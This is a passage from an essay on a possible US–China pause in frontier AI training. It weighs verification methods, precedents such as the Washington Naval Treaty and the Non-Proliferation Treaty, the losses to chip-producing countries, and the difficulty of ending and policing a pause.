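| Repeating parts of a declared training run | 3 | Developers would have to reveal code and data |
| Monitoring where researchers work | 2 | Researchers would lose privacy and perhaps job offers |

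In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in the H20 chips the company sold in China. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. A treaty could put such a switch under joint control, but China would still have to trust hardware that an American company designed, and the Pentagon would have to accept the same switch in its own computers.

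Exempting military sites would remove much of this opposition, but a government that wanted to cheat could then put its chips there. A more promising compromise would let inspectors measure a military site's electricity use and network connections from outside. This might show that no large training job was running, without revealing what the computers were doing. Some of the proposals include such measurements, though the technology is not yet finished.

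### The Washington Naval Treaty

Rival powers have stopped an expensive arms race before. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 large warships, 30 of them American. The following February the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty that fixed their battleship tonnage in a ratio of about 5:5:3:1.75:1.75 and stopped almost all building of new battleships for ten years.

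Japan's navy had wanted 70% of American strength and got 60%. Tokyo accepted partly because the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, which was a small concession for them at the time. American codebreakers had also read Japan's telegrams and knew how far it would compromise. The Americans gave up a building programme that would have made their fleet the largest in the world, and they recovered some of their investment by turning two unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers. Owners of a half-built AI data centre could similarly use it to run existing models.

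The treaty needed no inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and nobody could hide one. That gave each country far longer to respond to cheating than Gan's 12 months. But the treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, so the powers competed to build those and had to negotiate new limits in London in 1930. Many Japanese officers saw the ratio as a humiliation. Japan announced its withdrawal in December 1934, the limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and Japan then built battleships nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed.

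An AI treaty would run into both problems. A cap on training runs would move competition to whatever it left free, such as better algorithms or more computing time for each answer. A ratio would also be difficult to agree. If China received 60% of American compute, as Japan did with battleships, it would have more than eight times its 7% share. Gan gives a formula for a follower that is six months behind and copies nothing from the leader. With 7% of the leader's compute it would need about 13 months to catch up, but with 60% it would need only

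12 × log₂(1 + 0.293 ÷ √0.6) ≈ 5.6 months.

That is too short for an agreement at the monitoring cost in Gan's example, but would be long enough at half that cost. An offer generous enough to satisfy Chinese leaders could therefore alarm American ones. The United States might do better to offer something less useful for a breakout, such as access to its best existing models or lower tariffs.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

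The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows how such an exchange can work on a larger scale. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return they were promised civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to negotiate disarmament. Almost every country joined. India, Pakistan and Israel did not, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

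The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor precedent for a halt by the two leading powers, since it let the countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, and the world's stockpile kept growing until 1986. The treaty is more relevant to what would happen after the United States and China had agreed, when they would need other countries not to build what they had given up. In return, they could offer those countries access to existing models and to chips in monitored data centres. Many governments would resent a permanent division of countries into two classes, as India did in 1968. But a pause would be easier to defend than the treaty was, because it would also bind the two leaders.

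Civilian AI is also harder to separate from dangerous AI than nuclear power is from nuclear weapons. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to about 5%, while a bomb needs about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. A chip used to answer a student's question can also help train a new model, so inspectors would have to monitor how chips are used after delivery. Even nuclear inspectors missed a great deal when they looked only where governments invited them. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting.

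### What the countries in between could lose

A pause that limited chip production would need help from places that neither the United States nor China governs, at least in practice. Each of these places could block the pause, and each would lose income under a deal that the two powers had made without asking its permission.

| Place | Main losses | What the large powers might offer |
|---|---|---|
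| Taiwan | TSMC's orders for AI chips, and some protection from attack | Guaranteed orders for permitted chips, and security assurances |
| South Korea | Sales of fast memory by Samsung and SK Hynix | Long-term purchases or cash |
| Netherlands | ASML's orders for its most advanced machines | Freer sales of older machines, and the seat of the inspectorate |
| Gulf states | Planned data centres, and the value of stakes in AI companies | Monitored centres that run existing models |

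Taiwan has the most to fear from a pause. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's dependence on their chips helps to deter a Chinese invasion, and a pause would make those chips less important. They might also worry about becoming part of the bargain, since Xi raised Taiwan with Trump at the Shenzhen meeting where they discussed AI. Beijing would object to any security assurance to Taiwan and to any treaty that treated it as a state. Nuclear inspectors have avoided the problem of statehood by working in Taiwan for decades under an arrangement that involves the United States and does not require them to recognise the island's government.

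A pause would cost South Korea more than earlier international funds ever had to cover. Its semiconductor exports were worth about $142 billion in 2024, more than a fifth of its total exports, and AI has since raised demand for its memory chips. If a pause cut semiconductor exports by a quarter, the loss over three years would be more than 100 times what members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in 2023 to pay poorer countries over the same length of time. Chipmakers would use some of the spare capacity to make chips for ordinary phones and computers, but would sell them at lower prices.

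The Dutch could be easier to satisfy. Chinese customers are barred from buying ASML's most advanced machines but provided about 36% of its sales in 2024. A deal that protected the trade in older machines would benefit both the Netherlands and China, though it would also help China make more chips outside the agreement. The Netherlands also has experience hosting an international inspectorate, as the one for chemical weapons is based in The Hague.

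The Gulf states want to sell computing power as they sell oil. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts, nearly five times as much as Amazon's site at New Carlisle. The Emirates might host inspected data centres for running models on terms comparable to those they accepted for nuclear power, especially if their neighbours had to accept the same limits. In 2009 they gave up the right to enrich uranium or reprocess nuclear fuel in exchange for American nuclear cooperation, and a South Korean consortium went on to build four reactors there.

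### Is it easier to stop AI than to regulate it?

Dean Ball, a former Trump official, has pressed supporters of a pause to say how it would end and who would police it. MIRI's test for ending a pause is years of success in making AI do what people intend, but either government could claim that the other's scientists were exaggerating or hiding their results. Gan would end the pause on a fixed date, which is clearer. But if compute doubled every six months through a 36-month pause, developers would restart with 64 times as much as when they stopped, and models might improve very suddenly. Critics of a six-month pause made the same objection in 2023.

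The question of policing has no complete answer either. Koopmanschap and Barten do not explain how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home, or what should follow a violation. In Gan's model the only punishment is a return to the race. That threat might deter Washington and Beijing, but it would be a strange response to a small cluster in a third country, because both would be abandoning a pause they still wanted.

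Some supporters of a pause reply that stopping AI is easier than regulating it. A regulator has to decide whether each new model is safe, and nobody yet knows how to design the necessary tests for systems smarter than people. A halt only requires inspectors to establish that no large training runs are taking place. This argument has some merit, because inspectors can confirm that a data centre has no power much more easily than they can confirm that its safety procedures are adequate, and a simple prohibition gives companies less to argue about.

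The main pause proposals would leave existing models running, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training one. The two overlap because developers now do much of their training by running a model on problems and rewarding its successes. Koopmanschap and Barten note that better ways of checking what chips are doing would let permitted work continue and so increase political support for an agreement. Switching off every large cluster would be the easiest halt to police, but it would also take chatbots away from more than a billion people.
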